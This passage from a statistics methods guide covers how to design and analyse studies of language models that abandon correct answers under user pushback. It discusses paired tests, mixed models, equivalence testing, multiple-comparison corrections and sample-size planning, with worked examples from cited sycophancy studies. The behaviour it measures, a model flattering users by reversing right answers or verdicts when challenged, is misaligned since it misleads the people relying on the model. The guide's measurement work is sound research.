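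Grading errors can also distort a comparison, and a significance test can't detect them. When Aamir and Bin Adil graded replies by searching for the correct answer, they missed many reversals, because a model often mentions its old answer while giving it up. Having another model read the replies instead raised the measured reversal rates by about 18 points for Qwen and 24 for Llama, more than either of the differences they were testing. In their first attempt at model grading, the program that read the grader's labels searched for the word "correct", found it inside "incorrect", and gave the small Qwen model a perfect first-answer score.

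### Repeated replies and ratings

McNemar's test needs a single yes-or-no outcome per item and condition. If a researcher draws 20 replies per item, the outcome is a share of replies, and the natural analysis takes the difference between the two conditions' shares for each item. The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Gupta and colleagues used throughout, ranks the differences by size instead.

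Suppose the reversal rates on six items change by +40, +30, +25, +15, +10 and −5 percentage points between two conditions. The Wilcoxon test ranks the sizes of the changes from 1 to 6 and adds the ranks on each side, which gives 20 for the rises and 1 for the fall. If the conditions had the same effect, each change would be equally likely to be a rise or a fall. Only 4 of the 64 possible patterns of rises and falls are at least this uneven, so the p-value is 0.0625. The t-test gives about 0.03, but with six items it relies heavily on the assumption that the differences follow a normal distribution.

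A Wilcoxon result can point in the opposite direction from the average change. If 30 items rise by 5 points and 10 fall by 40, the average falls by 6.25 points, but the rises have the larger rank sum. A permutation test avoids this by testing the average itself. It randomly flips the sign of each item's difference, repeats this thousands of times and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. The library that Chandrahas describes includes this test.

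Standard software often approximates the Wilcoxon test's p-value, and the approximation is poor when few items change. Gupta and colleagues repeated one comparison on Qwen3 4B at full numerical precision. Moving the formatting instruction from the challenge to the question lowered the share of abandoned answers from 11.1% to zero, with a reported p-value of 0.0455. Those figures match a case in which 4 of 36 items changed, each from always abandoning the answer to never doing so. In that case the approximation gives 0.0455, but the exact p-value is 0.125. For the lower-precision run, where the share fell by 7.8 points, the paper gives a p-value of 0.017 in one table and 0.10 in another. The second fits a change on only three items. Reporting how many items changed would have shown how weak this evidence is.

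For ratings, the t-test treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. An ordinal model assumes only that the ratings have an order. The most common kind, the proportional-odds model, looks at every point at which a researcher could cut the scale:

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(Y > k)}{\Pr(Y \le k)} = \alpha_k + \beta x.$$

Here $Y$ is the rating, $k$ is the cut, and $x$ is 1 under the challenge and 0 in the control. Each cut has its own starting level $\alpha_k$, but the effect $\beta$ is the same at all of them. If 50%, 30% and 10% of the control ratings are above 2, 3 and 4, a challenge that doubles the odds raises those shares to 67%, 46% and 18%. The assumption of a common effect fails if, for example, a challenge changes doubtful ratings but not extreme ones. If both conditions use the same items, the model also needs a term for each item.

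### Several models and challenges in one analysis

A study with five models and five challenges has too many pairs of conditions for separate tests to be convenient. Mixed-effects logistic regression puts them into one equation. In a simple form, the probability $p_{ij}$ that item $i$ reverses in condition $j$ is

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha + \beta_j + u_i,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the effect of the condition and $u_i$ is item $i$'s own tendency to reverse. The method assumes that these tendencies follow a normal distribution and estimates its spread.

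*Talked Out of the Truth*, the study of models that reason about images, fitted such an equation to 13,548 replies on 388 items. Differences between items accounted for about 45% of the variation not explained by model, dataset, challenge or number of turns. Treating every reply as independent would have ignored these differences.

The odds ratios from a mixed model describe changes on a given item, so they are often much larger than the raw rates suggest. In the single-turn setting, the models' reasoning gave in to a plain assertion of the wrong answer 56.9% of the time and to an expression of strong conviction 24.6% of the time. The ratio of those rates is 2.3 and the marginal odds ratio is about 4, but the mixed model's odds ratio is 14.6. The paper warns that readers can't recover its odds ratios from the overall rates, but a reader who misses the warning could think the effect is several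 times larger than it is.

A single equation can also show whether one factor changes the effect of another, which statisticians call an interaction. When the challenge came with the question, appeals to authority made models give in more often than claimed consensus did (odds ratio 1.47, interval 1.09 to 1.97). When the challenge came after the model had answered, claimed consensus had the larger effect (0.49, interval 0.35 to 0.69). Pooling the two settings gives an odds ratio of 0.85 (interval 0.68 to 1.06), which looks like no difference.

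The equation has one tendency per item, shared by all five models. But an image that is hard for one model may be easy for another, and one model's replies to the same item under five challenges are probably more alike than the equation accounts for. The equation's intervals may therefore be too narrow. Including a separate tendency for each combination of item and model would help.

Generalized estimating equations (GEE) estimate how the average rate over all items changes between conditions, and adjust the standard errors for how similar the outcomes within an item are. The results are easier to compare with published reversal rates, but they don't describe the change on an individual item, and the standard errors are unreliable when there are few items.

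A bootstrap over whole items requires the fewest assumptions. The researcher draws items at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original. Each drawn item keeps all its conditions and repeated replies. The researcher calculates the result on the new sample, repeats the process about 2,000 times and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results. This works for almost any summary statistic, including the rank correlations that Huang and Zhang used to compare models.

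Resampling single conversations instead of whole questions would make the interval too narrow. In Aamir and Bin Adil's held-out half of the Qwen data, the model gave up its right answer in 44.6% of 276 conversations. Treating those conversations as independent gives an interval from about 39% to 50%. But they came from only 69 questions, each challenged four ways, and resampling whole questions gives 36% to 53%, which is about the precision expected from 126 independent conversations.

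The bootstrap fails when the observed reversal rate is zero. If a control produced no reversals in 200 items, every resample also contains none, so the interval runs from 0 to 0, even though the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

### When the control has no reversals

Logistic regression has a worse problem when the control has no reversals. Suppose a challenge reverses 98 of 200 verdicts and the control reverses none. The control's odds of reversal are $0/200$, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no finite coefficient fits the data best. The software keeps increasing the estimate until it stops, and may then print an enormous coefficient, an even larger standard error, and a p-value near 1 despite the large difference between conditions. Statisticians call this separation, or quasi-complete separation when, as here, only one of the two conditions has identical outcomes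 throughout.

Adding a small number to each cell of the table produces an odds ratio, but its size depends on the number added. The odds ratio is about 385 with 0.5 added to each cell and about 1,900 with 0.1.

Dutta and Moharir faced this problem and switched to a linear probability model, fitted with GEE and clustered by prompt. In its simplest form,

$$\Pr(\text{reversal}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x,$$

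where $x$ is 1 under a challenge and 0 in the control. With 0 and 98 reversals out of 200, $\beta_0$ is 0 and $\beta_1$ is 0.49, which reads directly as a rise of 49 percentage points. Their full version also included the type of challenge, the judge, the dataset, the judge's first confidence rating and the order of the responses.

This is a sensible answer for their data, but it has limits. A straight line can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Without interaction terms, the regression also assumes that each factor adds the same number of points everywhere, so an appeal to authority would have the same effect on both judges. It also gives a control rate of zero almost no uncertainty. An error of a point or so hardly matters beside an effect of 49 points, but it would matter for a judge that reverses only 2% of its verdicts when challenged.

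Firth's method is a form of logistic regression that pulls extreme estimates towards zero. It still expresses effects as odds ratios, and its estimates are always finite. For a single comparison of two conditions, McNemar's test works without regression.

### Showing that a challenge had little effect

A nonsignificant test doesn't show that a model is robust, because a small study will often miss a real effect. Suppose a mild challenge reverses 20 of 200 verdicts and the neutral follow-up reverses 16, with 12 verdicts reversed only by the challenge and 8 only by the follow-up. The difference is 2 points, with a p-value of 0.37 and a 95% interval from about −2 to 6 points. The challenge might therefore have no effect, or it might overturn 6 more verdicts in every 100 than the neutral follow-up does.

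An equivalence test assumes that the effect is large enough to matter, then checks whether the data rule this out. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest effect small enough to ignore. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely within the margin.

In this example, the 90% interval runs from −1.7 to 5.7 points, so the study hasn't shown that the challenge is harmless with a margin of 5 points. It would have with a margin of 6, so the researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the data.

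If a study of 1,000 items found the same proportions, the 90% interval would shrink to between 0.4 and 3.6 points, well within a 5-point margin, and McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.046. The effect would be statistically significant but too small to matter, and a report can state both without contradiction. A claim of robustness requires testing only the upper end of the interval, since few people would object if a challenge made reversals rarer.

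Gupta and colleagues apply this standard to their own null results. In their free-form experiment, moving the formatting instruction changed Qwen3 4B's follow rate by 0.7 points. An equivalence test with a preset margin of 4.5 points gave a p-value of 0.0415. They also report a Bayes factor of 11.9, meaning the data were about 12 times as probable under no effect as under the alternative they assumed. The Bayes factor depends on how large an effect they assumed under that alternative.

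The paper's other results were less clear. At the two strongest levels of challenge, naming an answer had small effects of 5.9 and 4.3 points, with Bayes factors of only 2.6 and 4.0. The paper classes the Bayes factor of 2.6 as inconclusive.

The margins also vary between comparisons, from 4.5 to 15.2 points, and the paper attributes the widest to the small number of items. A margin should depend on how large an effect must be to matter to someone using the model. Widening it when items are scarce makes the test easier for weaker studies to pass.

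*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) studies whether further training changes a model's behaviour, and two of its practices would suit persuasion research. When it detects no change, it reports how large a change it could have missed. It also compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. A persuasion study could run the same check by repeating the neutral follow-up and applying the full analysis to both runs.

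### Correcting for many comparisons

Comparing four challenges in pairs takes six tests. If no pair differed and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 would be $1 - 0.95^6$, or about 26%. The Bonferroni correction compensates by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests. Aamir and Bin Adil corrected for all six pairs in each model. The p-value for doubt against the emotional appeal rose to 0.040 for Qwen and 0.001 for Llama, both still below 0.05.

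Holm's method gives the same protection and detects at least as many effects. It tests the p-values from smallest to largest and raises the threshold after each significant result. Qwen's smallest p-value, 0.004, is below the first threshold of $0.05/6 = 0.0083$, and the next, 0.007, is below $0.05/5 = 0.01$. The third, 0.119, is above $0.05/4 = 0.0125$, so the procedure stops there. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, which suits a wide search for leads better than a test of one main claim.

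Correcting for multiple comparisons can change which gaps in a ranking are significant. Chandrahas reanalysed published scores for nine models on a knowledge benchmark of about 14,000 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, although their uncorrected p-values were below 0.05.

Researchers also have to decide which tests to group together when correcting for multiple comparisons. Gupta and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0059 for the formatting instruction's opposite effects on two models. The threshold for significance is 0.0167 among their six main tests, 0.0042 among the 13 from that experiment and 0.0021 among all 41, so the result is significant only with the first group. They argue reasonably that a study shouldn't face a stricter threshold for including replications and checks. But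 the narrow group is convincing only if the researchers chose it before they knew which results would stay significant.

Huang and Zhang applied Holm's method to nine tests of six hypotheses. They chose those tests after a first look at part of the data, and they acknowledge that the correction doesn't cover that choice. The paper's other results have intervals but no correction, so a few of the many intervals that exclude zero probably do so by chance.

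Checking a result on new data protects against false positives better than any formula. In a pilot with 50 questions, Aamir and Bin Adil found that Qwen dropped a right answer without replacing it in 5 of 24 conversations with claimed consensus and in none of 72 with the other challenges. The p-value was below 0.001, and they had a plausible explanation, since the consensus challenge asked the model to double-check. In the full study, Qwen did this in only 9 of 636 conversations, and 2 of those 9 involved claimed consensus.

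### Comparing effects between models

If a challenge has a significant effect on one model and no significant effect on another, it doesn't follow that the models differ. The effects may be nearly equal, with one p-value just below 0.05 and the other just above it, or one model's results may be noisier.

Gupta and colleagues warn against this mistake, and their data contain a clear example. In the free-form experiment with challenges that named an answer, moving the formatting instruction lowered the follow rate by 4.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B ($p = 0.003$) and by 4.8 points for Qwen3 4B ($p = 0.26$), so only the slightly smaller effect was significant.

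The right test compares the effects directly. If both models judged the same items, the researcher calculates the effect on each item for each model, subtracts one from the other and tests whether the average difference is zero. Gupta and colleagues did this for challenges that named no answer and found that the instruction's effect differed between the two models by 6.1 points on 188 shared items (p = 0.0475). This is weak evidence that the models differ, and it is weaker still because the effects were nearly equal when the challenge named an answer.

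If the models judged different items, the test uses the two estimates $d_1$ and $d_2$ and their standard errors:

$$z = \frac{d_1 - d_2}{\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2}}.$$

Aamir and Bin Adil don't directly test whether the effects differ between models, but their counts allow such a test. Qwen's reversal rate was 11.9 points higher under doubt than under the emotional appeal (standard error 4.1), while Llama's was 14.6 points lower (standard error 3.7). These effects differ by 26.6 points, with an interval from about 16 to 37 and a $z$ of 4.8. Two significant effects in opposite directions always indicate a difference between the models, but one significant and one nonsignificant effect may not.

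The formula treats the two sets of questions as independent, although both came from the same pool of 300 and probably overlap. Each set contains only the questions that one model initially answered correctly, so part of the difference between the models might come from the questions. Repeating the test on the questions that both models initially got right would remove that possibility.

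## How many items and repeated answers a study needs

The number of items the tests described above need to detect a difference depends on the study's design as well as the size of the difference. Detecting the 8-point gap between challenges A and B takes about 940 items in total if each challenge has its own items, but about 243 if both use the same ones. The calculations below assume a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power unless otherwise noted.

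### Comparing two rates

A result is significant when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all studies would fail to reach significance by chance. To detect the difference 80% of the time, a study needs a standard error small enough that the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 plus a margin of 0.84).

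For two separate groups of items with reversal rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The squared sum at the front is about 7.85.

| Reversal rates | Difference | Items in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 8% | 22 points | about 46 |
| 30% and 22% | 8 points | about 470 |
| 30% and 25% | 5 points | about 1,250 |

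A study therefore needs few items to show that challenge A causes more reversals than a neutral follow-up, but many to show that it causes more than a similar challenge. The figure of 46 is rough, because a control group that small would contain only about four reversals, and an exact test would need somewhat more items.

If both challenges use the same items, the answer depends on the discordant share $\psi$, the proportion of items that reverse under one challenge but not the other. With $\delta$ as the difference between the two rates, McNemar's test needs about

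$$N = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

In the 200-item example, 40 items are discordant, so $\psi$ is 20% and detecting an 8-point difference takes about 243 items. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses a slightly simpler formula that gives 238. Kotawala tested the formula on three pairs of models from a public leaderboard by repeatedly drawing samples of the recommended size. McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of 1,000 draws, close to the intended 80%.

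The next table keeps the difference at 8 points and changes only the discordant share.

| Discordant share | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 121 |
| 20% | 243 |
| 30% | 366 |
| 39% | 474 |

The last row shows what we would expect if reversals under A and B were independent. Even then, the paired study needs half as many distinct items as a study with two separate groups, because it uses each item in both conditions.

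### Estimating the discordant share

Published reversal rates put only loose bounds on the discordant share. If 30% of items reverse under A and 22% reverse under B, the share could be anywhere from 8% (if every item that reverses under B also reverses under A) to 52% (if no item reverses under both). A researcher therefore needs the paired counts from an earlier study or a pilot.

Aamir and Bin Adil published such counts for six comparisons between challenges. The discordant share ranged from 24% to 33%, so detecting an 8-point difference in their setting would take about 300 to 400 items. Their models were small and easily swayed, and a model that is harder to sway would probably have fewer discordant pairs.

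A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the share of discordant items. If 10 of 50 pilot items are discordant, the 95% interval for the share runs from about 11% to 33%, so the study could need anywhere from 135 to 400 items. One cautious choice is to plan for the upper limit of a one-sided 80% interval. That limit is about 25% here, which raises the requirement from 243 items at the observed 20% to 305.

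It is better to plan for the smallest difference that would matter to someone using the result than for the difference observed in the pilot. With 50 items and a fifth of them discordant, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so a true difference of 8 points could easily appear as 2 or 14. A researcher who planned for 14 points would run a main study with less than a third of the items needed to detect the true difference.

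### The precision of one rate

Some studies need only one rate, such as the share of verdicts that a moderation system would reverse on appeal. If 30 of 100 verdicts reverse, the usual 95% interval extends about 9 points to each side. To extend $w$ to each side, the study needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{w^2}$$

items. For a rate near 30%, that is about 320 items for 5 points either way and about 900 for 3 points.

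The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages over many observations roughly follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and true success rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often.

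Low reversal rates are a particular problem. If a model's true rate is 2%, about 13% of studies with 100 items will find no reversals, and the usual interval will then run from 0 to 0. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

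For 30 reversals in 100 items, the Wilson interval runs from 21.9% to 39.6%, almost the same as the usual one. For no reversals in 200 items, it runs from 0% to 1.9%.

A simpler calculation also works when a study finds no reversals. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent items is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of about 1.5% for 200 items. This limit is one-sided, which suits a claim that the rate is at most a certain size. The two-sided exact limit is about 1.8%.

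The same formula applies to repeated answers to a single item, and it gives the 13% limit for Huang and Zhang's 21 matching answers. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 matching answers. If a study calls items "unanimous" after only a few answers each, many of them may therefore be boundary items.

These limits all assume independent observations. In Dutta and Moharir's study, two judges each gave verdicts on the same 100 pairs, and none of the 200 verdicts reversed after the neutral follow-up. If the two judges always behaved alike, the study would effectively have 100 observations, and the upper limit would be about 3%.

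Comparisons between conditions are also less reliable with few items. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals for paired differences based on the normal approximation were too narrow in small samples, but they decline to say how large a sample must be for the approximation to be safe. At 500 items, Kotawala found false-alarm rates within 1.1 percentage points of the intended 5% for five kinds of paired test. The exact version of McNemar's test had a typical power of 76%, compared with the 80% expected from the formula, so a study planning to use it would need roughly 10% more items.

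### More items or more answers per item

The calculations so far use one answer per item in each condition. Averaging several answers for each item and condition reduces the noise from random text generation but not the differences between items.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that includes both. Suppose we could average endless answers to each item. Challenge A would still beat B by more on some items than on others, and $\omega^2$ is the variance of that gap between items. The noise in a single answer is $\sigma_A^2$ under A and $\sigma_B^2$ under B. With $K$ answers per item in each condition, the study needs

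$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\omega^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{K}\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

The table below assumes a between-item variance of 0.05, a total noise ($\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2$) of 0.20 and a difference of 8 points. These values are invented, but they imply a discordant share of about 26% with one answer per item, similar to the shares Aamir and Bin Adil found.

| Answers per item and condition | Items | Replies in total |
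|---|---|---|
| 1 | 307 | 614 |
| 2 | 184 | 736 |
| 5 | 111 | 1,110 |
| 20 | 74 | 2,960 |
| No limit | 62 | No limit |

Collecting five answers per item instead of one cuts the number of items needed by almost two thirds. Going from five to twenty reduces it by only 37 more and nearly triples the total number of answers. A study needs at least 62 items however many times each is repeated, because a small set of items might by chance favour one challenge.

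More items always means fewer replies in total, so repeats are worthwhile only when items are scarce or costly. Let $c_{\text{item}}$ be the cost of producing one item and $c_{\text{reply}}$ the cost of one more reply in both conditions. The cheapest number of repeats is about

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{\omega^2} \times \frac{c_{\text{item}}}{c_{\text{reply}}}}.$$

With the variances above, this gives 2 answers per item if an item costs as much as a pair of replies, and 10 if it costs 25 times as much because experts have to write and label it.

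To estimate the variances, a pilot needs at least two answers per item in each condition. The variation among answers to the same item within a condition gives estimates of $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$. Each item's average gap between conditions still contains some of this noise, so the researcher subtracts $(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)/K$ from the variance of the gaps across items to estimate $\omega^2$. For example, if the gaps have a variance of 0.09 in a pilot with five answers per item in each condition, and $\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 = 0.20$, then the estimate of $\omega^2$ is $0.09 - 0.20/5 = 0.05$.

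The result also depends on which part of the conversation the researcher repeats. If every repeat continues from the same saved first answer, averaging reduces the noise in the final replies but not the effect of that answer. Drawing a new first answer each time averages over both, though some of the new answers will give a different verdict.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to 0 to remove the noise. Suppose the chance of a "yes" is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across items. The variance between items is then $1/12$. At temperature 0, every item above 50% becomes a certain "yes" and every other item a certain "no", which raises the variance between items to $1/4$. This turns the noise in each item's answers into variance between items, which repeated answers can't reduce.

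Miller suggests that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000 questions to detect a 3-point difference between models. That advice comes from an example that needs 969 questions, but the example contains an arithmetic error. The two scores each have a variance of $1/12$ and their correlation is 0.5, so the variance of their difference is $1/6 - 1/12 = 1/12$, not the $1/9$ that Miller gives. The error doesn't affect the formula, and with the corrected value the example needs about 727 questions.

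### Items reused across models and challenges

A study can produce thousands of conversations from a few hundred items, but they are worth fewer independent observations, because the same items tend to reverse each time. The design effect measures how much this repetition increases the variance of an average. If each of $N$ items appears in $m$ conversations and two outcomes for the same item have a correlation of $\rho$, then

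$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad \text{effective number} = \frac{Nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

As $m$ grows, the effective number approaches $N/\rho$ and can never exceed it.

Aamir and Bin Adil published intervals that account for the repetition, from which we can calculate a correlation of about 0.4 for both of their models. Qwen's 636 conversations cover 159 right answers, or four conversations per answer, so the design effect is $1 + 3 \times 0.4 = 2.2$. For estimating an overall reversal rate, they give about as much information as 289 independent conversations. Even a thousand different challenges to each of the 159 answers would give less information than 400 independent conversations.

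The loss is greater in larger designs. In most tasks in *Jagged Judges*, nine judges and six kinds of pressure turned 100 items into at least 5,400 conversations. If conversations about the same item have a correlation of 0.4, 5,400 of them carry about as much information as 243 independent ones. Different models probably agree less than one model does with itself, but even a correlation of 0.1 raises that number to only about 860. The paper's main error bands come from resampling the models or the datasets, not the items, so they don't show how much the rates would change with a different set of 100 items.

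Reusing items is a disadvantage only when estimating an average, since paired comparisons depend on it. Even so, testing nine models on the same 100 items gives good evidence about those items and the differences between those models, but much weaker evidence about other items.

Items can also resemble one another, which makes a score less precise. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) examined a mathematics benchmark that generates many variants of each problem from a template. With one variant from each of 100 templates, a model's score typically varied by 2.7 points from one sample of problems to another. With ten variants from each of ten templates, also 100 problems in total, it varied by 9.2 points. A researcher who writes four versions of each moral vignette should expect a similar, if smaller, loss of precision.

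The design-effect formula predicted that the variation would grow 2.8 times, but Qiu measured about 3.5. The 100-template samples each contained a large share of the available templates, so they resembled one another more than the formula assumes. A version of the formula that accounted for this predicted the growth almost exactly. Qiu estimated the correlation from only 15 of the original questions behind the templates and tested the predictions on other questions. This suggests that a modest pilot can be useful here, although individual pilots were off by up to 16%.

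For a paired comparison, the relevant correlation is between the differences on related items. Even a small correlation matters if each group contains many items. Kotawala compared two models on a benchmark with about 859 questions in each of 14 subjects, where the differences within a subject had a correlation of only 0.036. This produced a design effect of 31.5, which raised the number of questions required from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

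### A shortcut that halves the sample

Kotawala also warns against a shortcut that gives about half the items a paired study needs. The shortcut multiplies $7.85/h^2$, an unpaired formula based on Cohen's h, by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two outcomes on the same item. For rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, it gives 515 items, when the correct number is 1,028.

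The shortcut gives too few items because $7.85/h^2$ allows for the sampling error in only one rate, and a difference contains the error in two. In the 200-item example, the correlation between reversals under A and B is about 0.50, and the shortcut gives about 118 items instead of 238. With half the necessary items, power falls from 80% to about 50%, so the researcher would miss a real 8-point difference about half the time.

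Kotawala attributes the smaller formula to Jacob Cohen's textbook, the program G*Power and the pwr package for the R programming language. In Kotawala's example, two separate groups would need about 1,470 items each, so a calculator that returned 736 per group would be wrong even before the adjustment for pairing. Researchers can check whether their own software has this problem, rather than assuming that it does, by entering an h of 0.2. The correct result is about 392 per group, and a result of 196 means that the calculation leaves out a factor of two.

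Kotawala doesn't claim to have found the error in published studies. Kotawala also describes Miller's formula as unpaired, but the formula above is paired, since $\omega^2$ already accounts for the correlation between conditions.

### Uncertainty that more items don't reduce

A sample-size formula accounts only for the sources of variation the researcher includes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examined the error that arises when a study uses one prompt and one grading model but draws conclusions about prompts and graders in general. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for the choice of prompt and grader, so the true uncertainty was about two to three times as large as it appeared.

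Adding items can't solve this problem. In the safety application, three models graded the same responses, and the choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Prompt wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three graders instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. On MMLU, where an answer key replaced the grader, most of the variance came from the questions, so adding questions was the best first step. Messing recommends a small pilot that varies each of these choices to find out which matters most.

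In a persuasion study, the wording of the challenge is probably the most important of these choices, since a small rewording shifted one of Huang and Zhang's results by 20 points. Suppose that rewording the two challenges would typically shift the difference between A and B by 5 points. With 243 items, the usual standard error is 2.8 points. Including the variation in wording raises it to

$$\sqrt{2.8^2 + 5^2} \approx 5.7 \text{ points}.$$

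Even with a million items, it would stay at 5 points. If the researcher writes four versions of each challenge and assigns each item to one matched pair of versions at random, the standard error falls to

$$\sqrt{2.8^2 + \frac{5^2}{4}} \approx 3.8 \text{ points},$$

without any extra replies. This adjustment is unnecessary if the conclusion concerns one exact message, such as the fixed text of an appeal form. Messing likewise notes that the wider intervals are too cautious when the researcher cares only about a fixed set of graders.

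### What published sample sizes can detect

Most studies can't change their size afterwards, so it is useful to solve the formula for the minimum detectable difference. The table gives this difference in percentage points for a paired comparison with one answer per item in each condition.

| Items | Studies of about this size | 10% discordant | 20% discordant | 30% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
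| 50 | *Jagged Judges*, political prompts | 12.2 | 17.3 | 21.2 |
| 100 | *Jagged Judges*, other datasets; Dutta and Moharir | 8.8 | 12.4 | 15.2 |
| 160 | Aamir and Bin Adil | 7.0 | 9.8 | 12.0 |
| 240 | Huang and Zhang | 5.7 | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| 400 | FlipFlop, two largest tasks | 4.4 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 | | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.8 |

Most of these studies are large enough for their main findings. In Dutta and Moharir's study, the reversal rate was 49 points higher after challenges than after the neutral follow-up, about four times the smallest difference that 100 items can reliably detect. The same study would often miss an 8-point difference between two types of challenge. Huang and Zhang collected several replies per item, so their minimum detectable difference is probably lower than the table shows. With the variances from the example above and unlimited replies per item, it would be about 4 points.

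The smallest difference a study can detect also depends on how consistent the model's answers are and how many paraphrases each question has. Kaplan's study of further training used batteries of only 30 to 35 questions. Its minimum detectable difference ranged from 2.5 points, where the model gave the same kind of answer about 95% of the time and each question had six paraphrases, to 23.3 points for single questions with no paraphrases.

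### Items lost by selecting on the first answer

Aamir and Bin Adil could use only a little over half of their 300 questions to measure each model's harmful reversal rate. A study that needs 243 correct first answers from a model with 55% accuracy must start with about 440 questions.

The beneficial rate is harder to measure for strong models because they give fewer wrong answers. If a model is 90% accurate, a study needs about 270 questions to get 243 right answers, but 2,430 to get 243 wrong ones. Wrong answers can also be scarce for weak models if the researchers keep few of them. In one half of the Qwen data, Aamir and Bin Adil had only 18 questions with wrong first answers. They estimated that the model corrected 13.9% of those answers, with an interval from 2.5% to 28.4%.

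A study needs even more questions if it compares two models only on those that both got right at first. If each model has 55% accuracy and their errors are unrelated, only about 30% of the questions qualify. Models tend to get the same questions right, so the real share is usually higher, and a pilot study can measure it.

### Interactions

Testing for an interaction, such as whether challenge A is more effective than B by a wider margin in one model than in another, takes a larger sample than testing for the difference within one model, because the result contains the noise from both comparisons.

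Suppose A beats B by 8 points in one model and ties with it in the other, with a fifth of the items discordant in each model. Detecting the interaction takes about 480 items per model, twice as many as detecting the 8-point effect in the first model alone. If the effect in the second model is 4 points instead of zero, the interaction is also 4 points, and detecting it takes about 1,900 items per model. Using the same items for both models reduces these numbers if the effects on each item are correlated across models.

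Aamir and Bin Adil's study had about 160 items per model, which made its minimum detectable interaction about 15 points. The difference in their data was 26.6 points, well above that minimum. A study of that size would usually miss the more common case where a challenge works on both models but somewhat better on one.

### Exaggerated effects in small studies

When a small study finds a significant difference, its estimate is usually too large. Suppose the true difference is 4 points and a fifth of the items are discordant. With 100 items, the standard error is about 4.5 points, so only estimates of roughly 9 points or more are significant. About 14% of such studies would find a significant difference in the right direction, and their average estimate would be about 11 points, almost three times the true difference. With 1,000 items, about 80% of studies would find one, and their average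 estimate would be about 4.5 points.

This exaggeration becomes common in the literature if researchers publish only significant results, or if they test many challenges and highlight the strongest. Kaplan gives an example from research on model behaviour, in which a preliminary run showed an effect of about 18 points, with an interval from 7 to 30. Kaplan chose that measure for further study partly because it had shifted so clearly, then wrote new questions and found an effect of 12 points. The first estimate's interval includes the second estimate, so we can't conclude from this one pair of results that selection caused the decrease.

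### Planning a study

The following procedure uses a paired comparison of two challenges as its example.

1. Write down the main comparison, the outcome and the smallest difference that would matter. In the example, the outcome is the harmful reversal rate and the difference is 8 points.

2. Use the same items in every condition, including the control, and decide how many boundary items to include. Write several versions of each challenge if the conclusion should extend beyond one wording.

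3. Run a pilot on 50 to 100 items with at least two replies per item and condition. Record the discordant share, the accuracy of the first answers, the noise within items and the share of replies without a readable verdict.

4. Calculate the number of items from a cautious value of the discordant share. If 10 of 50 pilot items are discordant, use 25% instead of 20%, which gives 305 items.

5. Increase that number for everything that will reduce the effective sample. Suppose the study makes three main comparisons with a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the requirement by 1.33. Each vignette comes in two versions whose differences have a correlation of 0.2, which multiplies it by 1.2. The model gets 70% of first answers right, and 97% of conversations produce a readable verdict. The study then needs

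$$\frac{305 \times 1.33 \times 1.2}{0.70 \times 0.97} \approx 720 \text{ items}.$$

6. Simulate the whole study a few thousand times with invented data that resemble the pilot, apply the planned test to each simulated dataset and count how often it finds the difference. This catches errors in the formulas and problems with small counts. The Python library that Chandrahas describes can simulate correlated results, but its quick formula treats the two groups as separate and will usually ask for more items than a paired study needs.

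7. If 720 items are too many, consider collecting more replies per item or dropping one of the comparisons. Otherwise, calculate the minimum detectable difference for the number of items available. If it is much larger than any plausible effect, the study isn't worth running in that form.

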